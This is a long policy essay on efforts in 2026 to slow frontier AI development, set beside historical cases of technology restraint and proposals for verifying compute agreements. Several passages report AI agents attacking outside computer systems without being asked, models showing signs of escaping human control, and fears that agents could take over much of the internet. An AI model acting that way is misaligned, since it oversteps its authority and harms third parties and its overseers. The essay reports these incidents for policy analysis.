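3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

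He thought some global agreements would be much easier to reach than others, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Governments might readily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to get rivals to test their models before release, and hardest to get a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compared this limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

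Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, AI agents had, in several incidents, attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The worst incident involved OpenAI's agents, but Anthropic had had milder ones. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

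Neither reason involved new information about China. In terms of Grace's game, Amodei had raised his estimate of p, the chance that building AI ends in disaster, without lowering his estimate of the chance that the rival would build it. Yet his view of what was feasible changed along with his view of the danger. This suggests that when he called a slowdown untenable in January, he was partly judging that it wasn't worth the difficulty.

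He may also have changed his mind less than it seems. He had ruled out a "substantial" slowdown, not one of a few weeks, and in his September essay he limits any slowdown by democracies to the size of their lead over China. He puts that lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. But he also wrote that "an extra year or two" of work on alignment, which means getting models to do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk. If both figures are right, the American lead alone doesn't provide enough time, so either China must slow down too or the United States must increase its lead.

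In his November essay, Amodei calls for cooperation with China on safety while the United States keeps restricting China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic also argued in a 2026 policy paper that democracies must stay ahead and should avoid making it easier for China's government to catch up. A Chinese official who read both might reasonably suspect that an American offer to slow down was meant to preserve the American lead. Eisenhower's scientists recommended a nuclear test ban in 1958 partly to preserve an American lead, and the Soviets still agreed to one in 1963.

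By the end of November, Amodei had again ruled out stopping or pausing, but Anthropic had begun to slow itself slightly. It delayed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Lotz reported that the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to build better ones.

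Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company finished three such models a year, its researchers would have to do without their newest model for 42 days a year under Anthropic's rule, and for 180 to 270 days, or half to three-quarters of the year, under the proposed law. They could still use older models, so research would slow down but not stop.

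### The other companies agree

Three of Amodei's main competitors endorsed his September essay within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same kind of access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

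Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning publicly that AI threatened humanity. Amodei's essay linked to Pacing the Frontier, an open letter in which employees of frontier AI companies discussed slowing AI so that safety research could catch up.

Congressional elections were seven weeks away, and Berkowitz writes that legislators had suddenly realized they could win votes by cracking down on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning for a pause and a ban on the most advanced systems. Berkowitz thinks endorsing safety might have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, the executives had a reason to say they wanted a slowdown whether or not they wanted one.

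### What the public wants

Polls have found that most Americans favor caution, but the results depend on what pollsters ask. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restraint, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. In that survey, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% preferred fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI under those conditions and people who would never accept it.

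In the same year, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. Neither question covered what people would want if China carried on developing AI, the situation that most worries people who say AI can't be stopped.

Well over 100,000 people have also signed a 2025 statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. They want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that the signatories include five Nobel laureates and public figures from both the left and the right. This shows wide support for the idea, but a petition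 doesn't measure how many people disagree.

Voters have been more decisive about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. In November 2026, 46 of 47 local votes on data centers went against them. People object to data centers for many reasons, including their use of electricity and water, so these votes are weak evidence of what voters think about superintelligence. But they could still slow AI. Like a nuclear reactor, a data center is large, visible and fixed in place, so local opponents can block it. A company whose project fails in one county can try another, as utilities did, until it runs out of places that will accept one.

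### What companies and governments did

OpenAI took the first large step after the September essay. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that the company dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

On 29 September several companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Less than two weeks earlier, ABC News had listed Trump's resistance among the obstacles to a slowdown. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls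 are due a month later.

That month, the White House also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. If it works, each government could learn about a dangerous failure in the other country before assuming it was an attack.

In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the kind of access Anthropic's own staff have. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organizations in November. The evaluators can publish their findings, but the companies can remove confidential information.

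| Measure in 2026 | Effect on the speed of development |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra** | Delayed a release |
| **White House Accord** | Requires no slowdown |
| **US–China hotline** | None, though it may help build trust |
| **Outside evaluators in the companies** | None yet, but they could check a later promise to slow down |
| **Anthropic's delay and waiting period** | A few weeks |

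Most of these measures make AI development easier to supervise without making it slower. They still matter for getting companies to slow down together, because a company that fears its rivals will cheat can more easily promise to slow down if outsiders can see what those rivals are doing.

Members of Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Democrats proposed most of this legislation and, according to Parekh, will control both houses of Congress from January, but a Republican president could still veto a bill.

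Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin. In METR's original measurements, the length of the tasks AI models could complete was doubling every four months. If that continued, models would be completing tasks about 23 times as long by the time the rules took effect (2 to the power of 18/4). METR mostly measured tasks whose answers a computer can check, so AI's overall usefulness would probably grow less.

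### What stands in the way

Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down. Each company may decide on its own to delay a model, but if several promise each other to do so, a court may treat this as an illegal agreement to limit what customers can buy. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers made this claim six days after the companies' September statements, suing all four over their leaders' public support for slower development.

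Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that companies could begin without one. Altman is right about work that each company can do alone. But reassuring a company that fears its rivals would take an exchange of promises, which is legally risky. Biologists did not face this problem in 1974 because they were not selling anything. Congress could remove the problem by legislating a speed limit for AI development, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors.

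People mention rivalry with China more than any other obstacle to a slowdown. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart, and David Sacks, a former Trump official, repeated the argument that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Two months later, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that leading models already showed signs of escaping human control and that a sudden growth in machine intelligence could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject from such an authoritative Chinese source, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, 2026).

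The essay in the party journal counts against the assumption that China's leaders don't see the danger. But it isn't government policy, and a government can take a danger seriously and still want to develop the technology first, as the American government did in 1950. *America First*, an essay published on Substack, questions whether China is currently an obstacle. It argues that only the United States can now produce a frontier model, so it might be able to slow progress alone. How long it could do so would depend on how quickly Chinese companies closed a gap that Amodei measures in months.

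The companies have also committed a great deal of money. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in that quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing. At that rate, the commitments equal 13 years of revenue. The company can only meet them by growing very quickly, which would be hard during a long slowdown.

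Investors did not seem to mind a short delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day Amodei announced a six-week delay, 11 days after the company had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares may have risen for other reasons. The result shows that a chief executive can announce a delay of this length without an immediate shareholder revolt, but it is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a delay of a year.

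### Objections to slowing down

One objection is that slowing AI would help the companies already ahead. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know they wanted rules to protect themselves from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition for money and market share is dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and he does not think the industry should police itself.

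Both sides can find some support in Anthropic's conduct. Its delay is what Sacks asked for, though on a small scale. But *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company had been circulating a bill in Congress that safety advocates considered weaker than the main bill already there. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei called for a law that would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety also improved.

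Some people who want a slowdown also distrust Anthropic. Amodei says his company leads a "race to the top" in which competitors copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that its competitors copy that too. He still supports much of Amodei's proposed legislation. A self-interested company can propose a good law, and legislators can judge the law by what it would require of the company.

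Other critics think the danger is exaggerated. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) notes that three years after the first pause letter, AI is in much wider use, humanity is still here, and American unemployment is only 4.3%. That is fair evidence against predictions of a disaster by now. But the 2023 signatories were mostly worried about more powerful systems that nobody had built yet, and we can't learn much about the danger of those systems from three safe years.

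Another worry is that a pause might never end. Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a campaign for a general pause could lead to an indefinite one, which he thought would probably do more harm than good. A worldwide ban would need a powerful international authority to enforce it, and that authority might be hard to remove. The economist Robin Hanson has long warned that elites around the world tend to adopt the same restrictions without any treaty, so a technology such as nuclear power can stagnate almost everywhere at once. American reactor construction supports their concern, because it stayed stopped long after the original reasons for stopping had weakened.

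Anyone who accepts this argument must give up at least the strongest version of the infeasibility claim, because a pause cannot be both impossible and permanent. But the two objections could apply to different kinds of pause. Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause that wasn't worldwide would push research into countries with looser rules. A national pause might therefore be too weak to work, while a worldwide one might be strong enough to do harm. Amodei tries to avoid both problems by tying each delay to specific safety work, but someone would still have to decide when that work was good enough.

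Delay also has a direct cost if AI turns out as well as its developers hope. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a fifth of those deaths, and that a year's delay would postpone this benefit by a year. The delay would cost 12 million lives. There are about 8.2 billion people alive, so in terms of their lives alone, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.15 percentage points:

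12 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0015.

For a pause of 50 years, the same calculation requires a reduction of more than 7 percentage points, even before counting the people who would be born in the meantime. Anyone who thinks the danger is considerable and the time would be well used can therefore easily justify a short delay. A long one is much harder to justify, so it matters whether Barnett is right that short pauses tend to become long. People who also count future generations will accept much longer delays, because they consider extinction a far greater loss.

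### Has progress slowed?

Nothing published by early December 2026 shows that the calls for pacing have slowed AI. The most detailed study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the study, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The researchers tentatively estimated that help from AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

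The figure is quite uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyze the tests, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check the study properly without that evidence.

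These figures help to show how much a delay of six weeks might achieve. Suppose, generously, that Anthropic made no progress at all for six weeks of a year and worked at its new speed for the other 46:

| New speed, compared with a year earlier | Progress over the year, in weeks of work at the old speed |
|---|---|
| **1.1 times** | 51 |
| **1.4 times** | 64 |
| **2 times** | 92 |
| **2.9 times** | 133 |

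The delay would cancel the whole acceleration only if METR's lowest figure were right. At METR's central estimate, Anthropic would still make about 77% more progress than in a year at the old speed.

Other evidence suggests that AI was speeding up before the delay began. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures, apparently because of models trained to reason through a problem before answering. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

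Some people doubt that AI is improving this fast outside benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He found that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could complete grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

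Naam's findings are a reason to doubt the most dramatic forecasts, but they don't show that a slowdown has begun. The models were still improving, though by less than the forecasts predicted, and most of the period he studied came before Amodei's September essay. The effect of any restraint will also become harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' abilities are getting harder to measure as they grow.

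### Was pessimism the obstacle?

Amodei's account is the best evidence that pessimism held back attempts at restraint. He wrote in June that he had asked only for what felt possible. When he asked for much more in September, three competitors publicly agreed the same day, and the White House accord followed within three weeks. By then, at least, influential people were willing to support more than he had assumed at the start of the year.

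However, they might have refused in January. The incidents with AI agents, faster progress and an election campaign in which voters were angry about AI all came between the two essays. Biggs's test requires changing only the belief, but these other conditions changed too. The order of events suggests that people first came to fear the technology, then became more hopeful about restraint because they wanted it more.

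The companies' behavior after 12 September also suggests that distrust of one another was only part of the problem. If each had been racing only because it expected the others to race, their public agreement should have led to a large slowdown. Instead, OpenAI withheld one model for safety reasons of its own, and Anthropic delayed another by six weeks. Perhaps they did not believe each other. A statement on social media is easy to make, and none made the offer that Irving describes, to stop for as long as the others did. But they also had investors to satisfy, a lawsuit to worry about and a competitor in China that had promised nothing.

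Whether China would agree to slow down is still unknown. The hotline shows that the two governments can cooperate on AI when neither has to give anything up. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the danger is as great as Amodei says, an agreement among democracies won't be enough. It proposes that the United Nations begin work on verification before AI makes its next major advance. Amodei now wants the United States to seek a speed limit with China, less than a year after he wrote that authoritarian countries would keep going.

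## What decides whether governments can slow a technology together

By December 2026, calls to slow AI had produced delays of a few weeks. Restraints on some other technologies have lasted decades, and comparing them with failed attempts gives some idea of what made the difference. The ratings are rough and were made with knowledge of how each case turned out. "Value given up" means what the people holding back thought they were losing at the time.

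| Restraint | Danger to the restrainer | Value given up | Substitute | Capable parties | Chokepoint or other control | Checking | Military use | Visible accident | Openings for the public | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New US reactors** | Some | Medium | Coal, gas | Several countries | Licenses | Easy | Little | Yes, after orders fell | Many | 35 years |
| **Austrian reactors** | Some | Medium | Coal, imports | Several countries | National law | Easy | None | No | Referendum | 48 years so far |
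| **New German reactors** | Some | Medium | Coal, gas, wind, sun | Several countries | National law | Easy | Little | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Many | 24 years so far |
| **French reactors** | Some | High | Few | Several countries | State utility | Easy | Little | Chernobyl | Few | Never began |
| **Gene-splicing** | High | Low | None | A few laboratories | Research money | Fairly easy | Some | No | Few | 7 months, then rules |
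| **Cloned and edited babies** | Low | Low | IVF, embryo testing | Many laboratories | Funding, ethics boards | Hard | Little | No | Some | 29 years so far, one known breach |
| **Supersonic airliners over the US** | Some | Low | Ordinary jets | A few countries | Airspace | Easy | Little | No | Many | 53 years so far |
| **737 MAX flights** | High | Low | Older jets | Dozens of countries | Airspace | Easy | None | Two crashes | Some | 20 months in the US |
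| **Nuclear tests above ground** | Some | Low | Underground tests | Four countries | None | Easy | High | Fallout in 1954 | Some | 63 years so far, for three countries |
| **Spread of nuclear weapons** | High | High | Allies' protection | Dozens of countries | Enriched uranium, plutonium | Fairly hard | High | Hiroshima | Few | 56 years so far, with exceptions |
| **Biological weapons** | Some | Low | Nuclear weapons | Dozens of countries | None | Hard | Some | No | Few | US: 57 years so far. Soviet Union: about two |
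| **Hydrogen bomb** | High | High | Large atomic bombs | Two countries | None | Fairly easy | High | No | None | Never began |
| **Ozone-destroying chemicals** | High | Low | New chemicals | Dozens of countries | Trade | Fairly easy | None | Ozone hole | Some | 39 years so far |
| **Genetically modified crops in Europe** | Disputed | Medium | Ordinary crops | Several countries | Sales approval | Easy | None | No | Many | 28 years so far, now loosening |

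In all ten restraints that lasted more than 20 years, the people who held back could get much of what they gave up in another way. Austrians burned coal and imported electricity, airlines flew slower jets, and the superpowers tested their bombs underground. France, which had little coal or oil, built nuclear reactors despite large protests. But a substitute isn't always enough to bring about restraint, since the Soviet Union built a secret germ-weapons industry even though it had thousands of nuclear weapons.

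Restraint also depends on what a country loses if others go ahead. The United States lost nothing when France built a reactor, but it might have lost a war if the Soviet Union had built a hydrogen bomb and it had not. Military use makes restraint harder mainly for this reason, but countries can still hold back when doing so puts them at little risk. The parties to the test ban could keep improving their weapons, and most countries without nuclear weapons had either a protector or no nuclear-armed enemy.

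Verification matters only when somebody would gain by cheating. Nobody inspects the world's fertility clinics for human clones, but the restraint has held because few people want a clone. By contrast, governments agreed to ban the kinds of nuclear tests they could detect from abroad, but failed for another three decades to ban the rest.

The number of capable parties and the occurrence of accidents are poor guides to whether a technology was restrained. Only two countries could have built a hydrogen bomb in 1950, and both did, while dozens that could have built nuclear weapons have not, even though agreement should be easier among fewer parties. Accidents seem to affect when people act more than whether they act. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash, but Chernobyl did not stop the French nuclear power program, and Austrians rejected their reactor before any famous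 accident.

Fear of a technology doesn't reliably lead governments to restrain it either. Oppenheimer's committee thought the hydrogen bomb was a danger to humanity, but Truman had it built because he feared a Soviet one more. People tend to hold back when their own version of a technology frightens them more than a rival's. Public pressure works where people can vote, sue or march, so it had little effect on the Soviet government or on the American decision, which officials debated mostly in secret.

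With 14 cases and nine factors, some patterns would appear by chance, as they could have in Kitschelt's comparison of four countries. The treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals and Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops are useful because each shows more clearly how one or two of the factors work.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals that seemed safe, and companies used them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol to reduce CFCs, and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Rich countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, according to *Accounting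 for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

A country that gave up CFCs paid the whole cost but shared the benefit with every other country, so each had a reason to let others act. Scott Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) explains how the Montreal Protocol overcame this problem. The treaty's main incentive for joining was a ban on trade between members and non-members in CFCs and products containing them. A country that stayed out would lose more of its market each time another country joined.

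Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, describe this as a tipping point, and a simplified example with invented numbers shows how it arises. Suppose 101 similar countries are each deciding whether to join. Giving up CFCs costs a country 2 units, after subtracting what it gains from its own cut. Each trading partner it loses costs it 0.05 units. If k of the other 100 countries have joined, joining costs 2 + 0.05(100 − k) and staying out costs 0.05k. (Other countries' cuts benefit it equally either way, so they drop out.) Joining is the cheaper choice when

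2 + 0.05(100 − k) < 0.05k, or in other words when k > 70.

If no other country has joined, a country loses 7 units by joining and nothing by staying out. If the other 100 have all joined, it loses 2 units by joining and 5 by staying out. Everyone joining and nobody joining are therefore both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the others to do. This is a coordination game like Grace's race at moderate levels of danger, except that the treaty's designers created it deliberately.

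Money and substitutes lower the tipping point, which is the number of members needed before it makes sense for another country to join. If a fund paid half the cost of giving up CFCs, joining would make sense once more than 60 others had joined. Rich countries set up such a fund for poorer ones and had put $2.27 billion into it by July 2007. But if giving up CFCs cost more than 5 units, a country would rather lose all its trading partners than comply, so no number of members would be enough.

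Negotiators also had to get the treaty past the tipping point, so they made it take effect only after enough countries had ratified it. This protected the first countries to join. Barrett and Dannenberg cite research by Ulrich Wagner showing that, because of the trade ban, early ratifications led other countries to ratify. In their own laboratory games, players linked trade to cooperation more often when they could do it on their own, but they were more likely to get everyone to cooperate when the link took effect only after enough players had voted for it.

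Members never had to carry out their threat to ban trade. Barrett thinks the threat was credible because the ban would also have stopped CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. He contrasts this with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had no effective penalty. A country that missed its target was supposed to make a larger cut in the next period, but it could first insist on a generous target for that period. Canada had promised to reduce its greenhouse gas emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, and by 2005 its emissions were 30 percentage points above that target.

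CFCs were unusually easy to restrict, even without the trade ban. Ozone loss harmed every country, replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were in the best position to sell the replacements. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the benefits were large enough to justify some influential countries acting alone. Trade penalties therefore helped most with countries that would otherwise have been reluctant to act. They would do less to persuade a country that valued the banned technology more than its trade.

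### Genetically modified crops in Europe

American farmers began growing genetically modified (GM) soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996. Scientists had added genes from other species, mostly to help the plants resist insects or weedkiller. That year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle, and many Europeans stopped trusting official assurances about food. From October 1998 the European Union approved no new GM crops, although it had no law against them.

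The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about Europe's halt on approving GM crops. Europe resumed approvals in 2004 under stricter rules, and in 2006 the WTO ruled that the halt had caused undue delay. The ruling changed little on European farms. A 2015 law let each member country ban GM crops on its own land, and more than half did. Approval for a new plant could take more than ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026).

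Europe could hold back on GM crops while others went ahead because it lost little by doing so. Its farmers kept growing ordinary crops, and it still got some of the benefit of GM crops by importing GM soybeans for animal feed. Its large market also influenced other countries. In 2004 the American company Monsanto dropped its plan to sell GM wheat, partly because North American farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. The same fear had a worse result in Zambia, whose government refused GM maize as food aid during a severe shortage in 2002, citing health risks and possible damage to exports.

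In 2026 Europe loosened its rules for plants made with newer techniques such as gene editing. Lithuania's Ministry of Environment's *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026) explains that regulators will treat a plant much like a conventional crop if its genetic changes could have occurred naturally or through ordinary breeding. This will start after a two-year preparation period, according to OFI Magazine's *European Parliament passes landmark new genomic techniques regulation*. The aims listed in ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026) include a more competitive farm sector and less dependence on outsiders.

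Worry about competitors therefore eventually helped to weaken Europe's restraint. But it took more than 25 years, and the change covers only part of the technology. Plants with genes from unrelated species still need the old kind of approval.

### Why a list of successes gives no success rate

Matthijs Maas, whose spreadsheet Grace used, has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology, though he says many need much more investigation. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of these cases. Edward Teller wanted a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The Soviet Union cancelled a plan for a national computer network.

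In one of Maas's examples, the self-fulfilling belief was that a technology had been banned, not that it couldn't be stopped. For centuries hardly anyone in England built mechanized sawmills, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, and this belief held the technology back much as a real ban would have.

Maas thinks people underestimate how often technologies are restrained. People remember the weapons that governments built and the treaties that failed, but they tend to forget cancelled projects. Historians may also conclude too easily that a cancelled technology would never have worked. *Technologies in Decline* likewise criticizes an "innovation bias" in scholarship, which has paid more attention to the rise of technologies than to their decline.

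Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, was more pessimistic in The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition* (2006), concluding that "Prohibitions are in effect postponements". He looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the previous 1,000 years and found about 40. A few lasted for centuries, such as Ming China's ban on ships for exploration, but recent ones were much shorter. He argued that a technology banned in one place thrives in another and later returns.

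Kelly's chart of how long bans lasted includes only bans that had ended by 2006, which makes recent bans look shorter than they are. Suppose that in every century half of all bans last 10 years and half last 100. By 2006, all the bans from 1850 would have ended, after an average of 55 years. Only the 10-year bans from 1950 would have ended, so the average on the chart would fall to 10 years even though bans lasted as long as before. Austria's ban on nuclear power, the American ban on supersonic flight and the Montreal Protocol were all still in force in 2006, so the chart could not include them.

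Even if Kelly is right that bans only postpone a technology, most people who want to slow AI are asking for a postponement. His definition also excludes many of Maas's cases, in which nobody issued a ban but a government cut off funding or a company lost interest.

Neither survey shows how often attempts at restraint succeed, because nobody has counted the attempts. If all 160 of Maas's cases were real successes, the success rate would be 80% with 200 serious attempts but 8% with 2,000. A list of successes also can't show what causes success. Even if every success had a substitute, that would be little evidence that substitutes help until someone checked how many of the failures had one too.

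The same problem affects AI Impacts' *Resisted technological temptations project*, which looked for cases in which people seemed to have resisted a valuable technology. This is a good way to learn how restraint works, but not how common it is. A survey of what happened to every technology for which scientists have publicly requested a moratorium since 1945 would come closer to a success rate.

The AI Impacts cases do reveal some mechanisms of restraint. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) notes that scientists have the most influence early, while a field is small. Climate scientists avoided research on cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight until Paul Crutzen, a prominent chemist, published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had increased more than twentyfold. Regulators also have a reason to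 be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for rejecting something good. Korzekwa's main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted, since society would gain from more reactors or faster vaccine trials but no single company could collect most of the benefit.

The longest worldwide pauses among restrained technologies have lasted about 50 years, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. The essay uses them to answer people who fear that a long AI pause would require a global police state. American reactor construction stopped without one, and the rest of the economy kept growing. This reply is fair for reactors, which nobody can build at home, but weaker for AI if dangerous systems eventually run on cheap computers.

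Many researchers draw lessons from nuclear history alone. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that compare AI to nuclear technology. Some of them warn that nuclear history happened only once. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body take control of dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve the American lead. China might see an AI agreement that froze the current ranking the same way.

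### How AI compares

| Factor | AI in December 2026 | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger to the restrainer** | AI that escaped control could harm the country that built it, though people disagree about how likely this is | Helps |
| **Value given up** | Very high for companies and governments | Hinders |
| **Substitutes** | Existing models and specialized ones | Helps somewhat |
| **Capable parties** | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Helps for now |
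| **Chokepoint** | Advanced chips | Helps |
| **Checking** | Possible for large data centers, not for small hidden ones | Mixed |
| **Military use** | High | Hinders |
| **Visible accident** | AI agents have attacked outside computers, without mass casualties | Helps somewhat |
| **Openings for the public** | Many in the United States, few in China | Mixed |

Several of these factors favor restraining AI, but adding them up would be misleading. The two that best distinguished the earlier cases were how much people gave up and how much they lost if a rival went ahead, and both are greater for AI than for almost any technology governments have restrained. Maas points out that some past technologies were easy to cancel because they needed years of work before they produced anything useful. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each model while developing the next.

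A good substitute would make it easier for governments to restrain AI together. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He wants governments to forbid that combination and let companies build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. Such tools could still help to develop drugs or write software. But Aguirre says that companies are racing to replace human workers, and a tool that needs a person to direct it is poorly suited to that. His proposal would therefore reduce society's sacrifice more than the companies'.

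Trade penalties like those in the Montreal Protocol could work against most countries, because they can't make advanced chips and would lose their supply if they stayed out of an agreement. The penalties would be much less effective against the United States or China. Restraint between those two would have to depend mainly on both fearing AI and on each being able to see what the other was doing.

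A policy to restrain AI may also have to stop a larger share of projects than policies on past technologies did. Korzekwa observes that two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, so a policy that prevents most plants prevents most of the danger. If a single AI system could cause a worldwide disaster, a policy that stopped nine projects out of ten might not be enough, though it could still delay the tenth.

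### How governments could check an agreement

Most proposals for an AI agreement would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model, because inspectors can count chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' work into three jobs: tracking new chips from the factory, checking that known data centers do nothing forbidden, and finding undeclared chips.

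New chips are the easiest to track because few companies are involved in making them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the special memory those processors need. Inspectors at a few factories could record every new chip and track it to a data center. A secret factory is unlikely to appear for years, because these factories are among the most complex ever built.

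For known data centers, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a registry of each chip's owner and location, which inspectors would compare with what they find. Inspectors could also install tamper-proof cameras and measure a building's electricity use and network traffic. If a company said it had used its chips for a permitted job, inspectors could rerun part of the job and check whether the result matched. As a last resort, inspectors could disconnect the chips and check that they stayed off, but then nobody could use them for anything.

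On-site evaluators, like those Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in 2026, could learn things that counting chips doesn't reveal, because they can read internal records and ask engineers what a training run is for. But they are there only because the companies invited them, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to admit the other's inspectors, who might learn military or commercial secrets.

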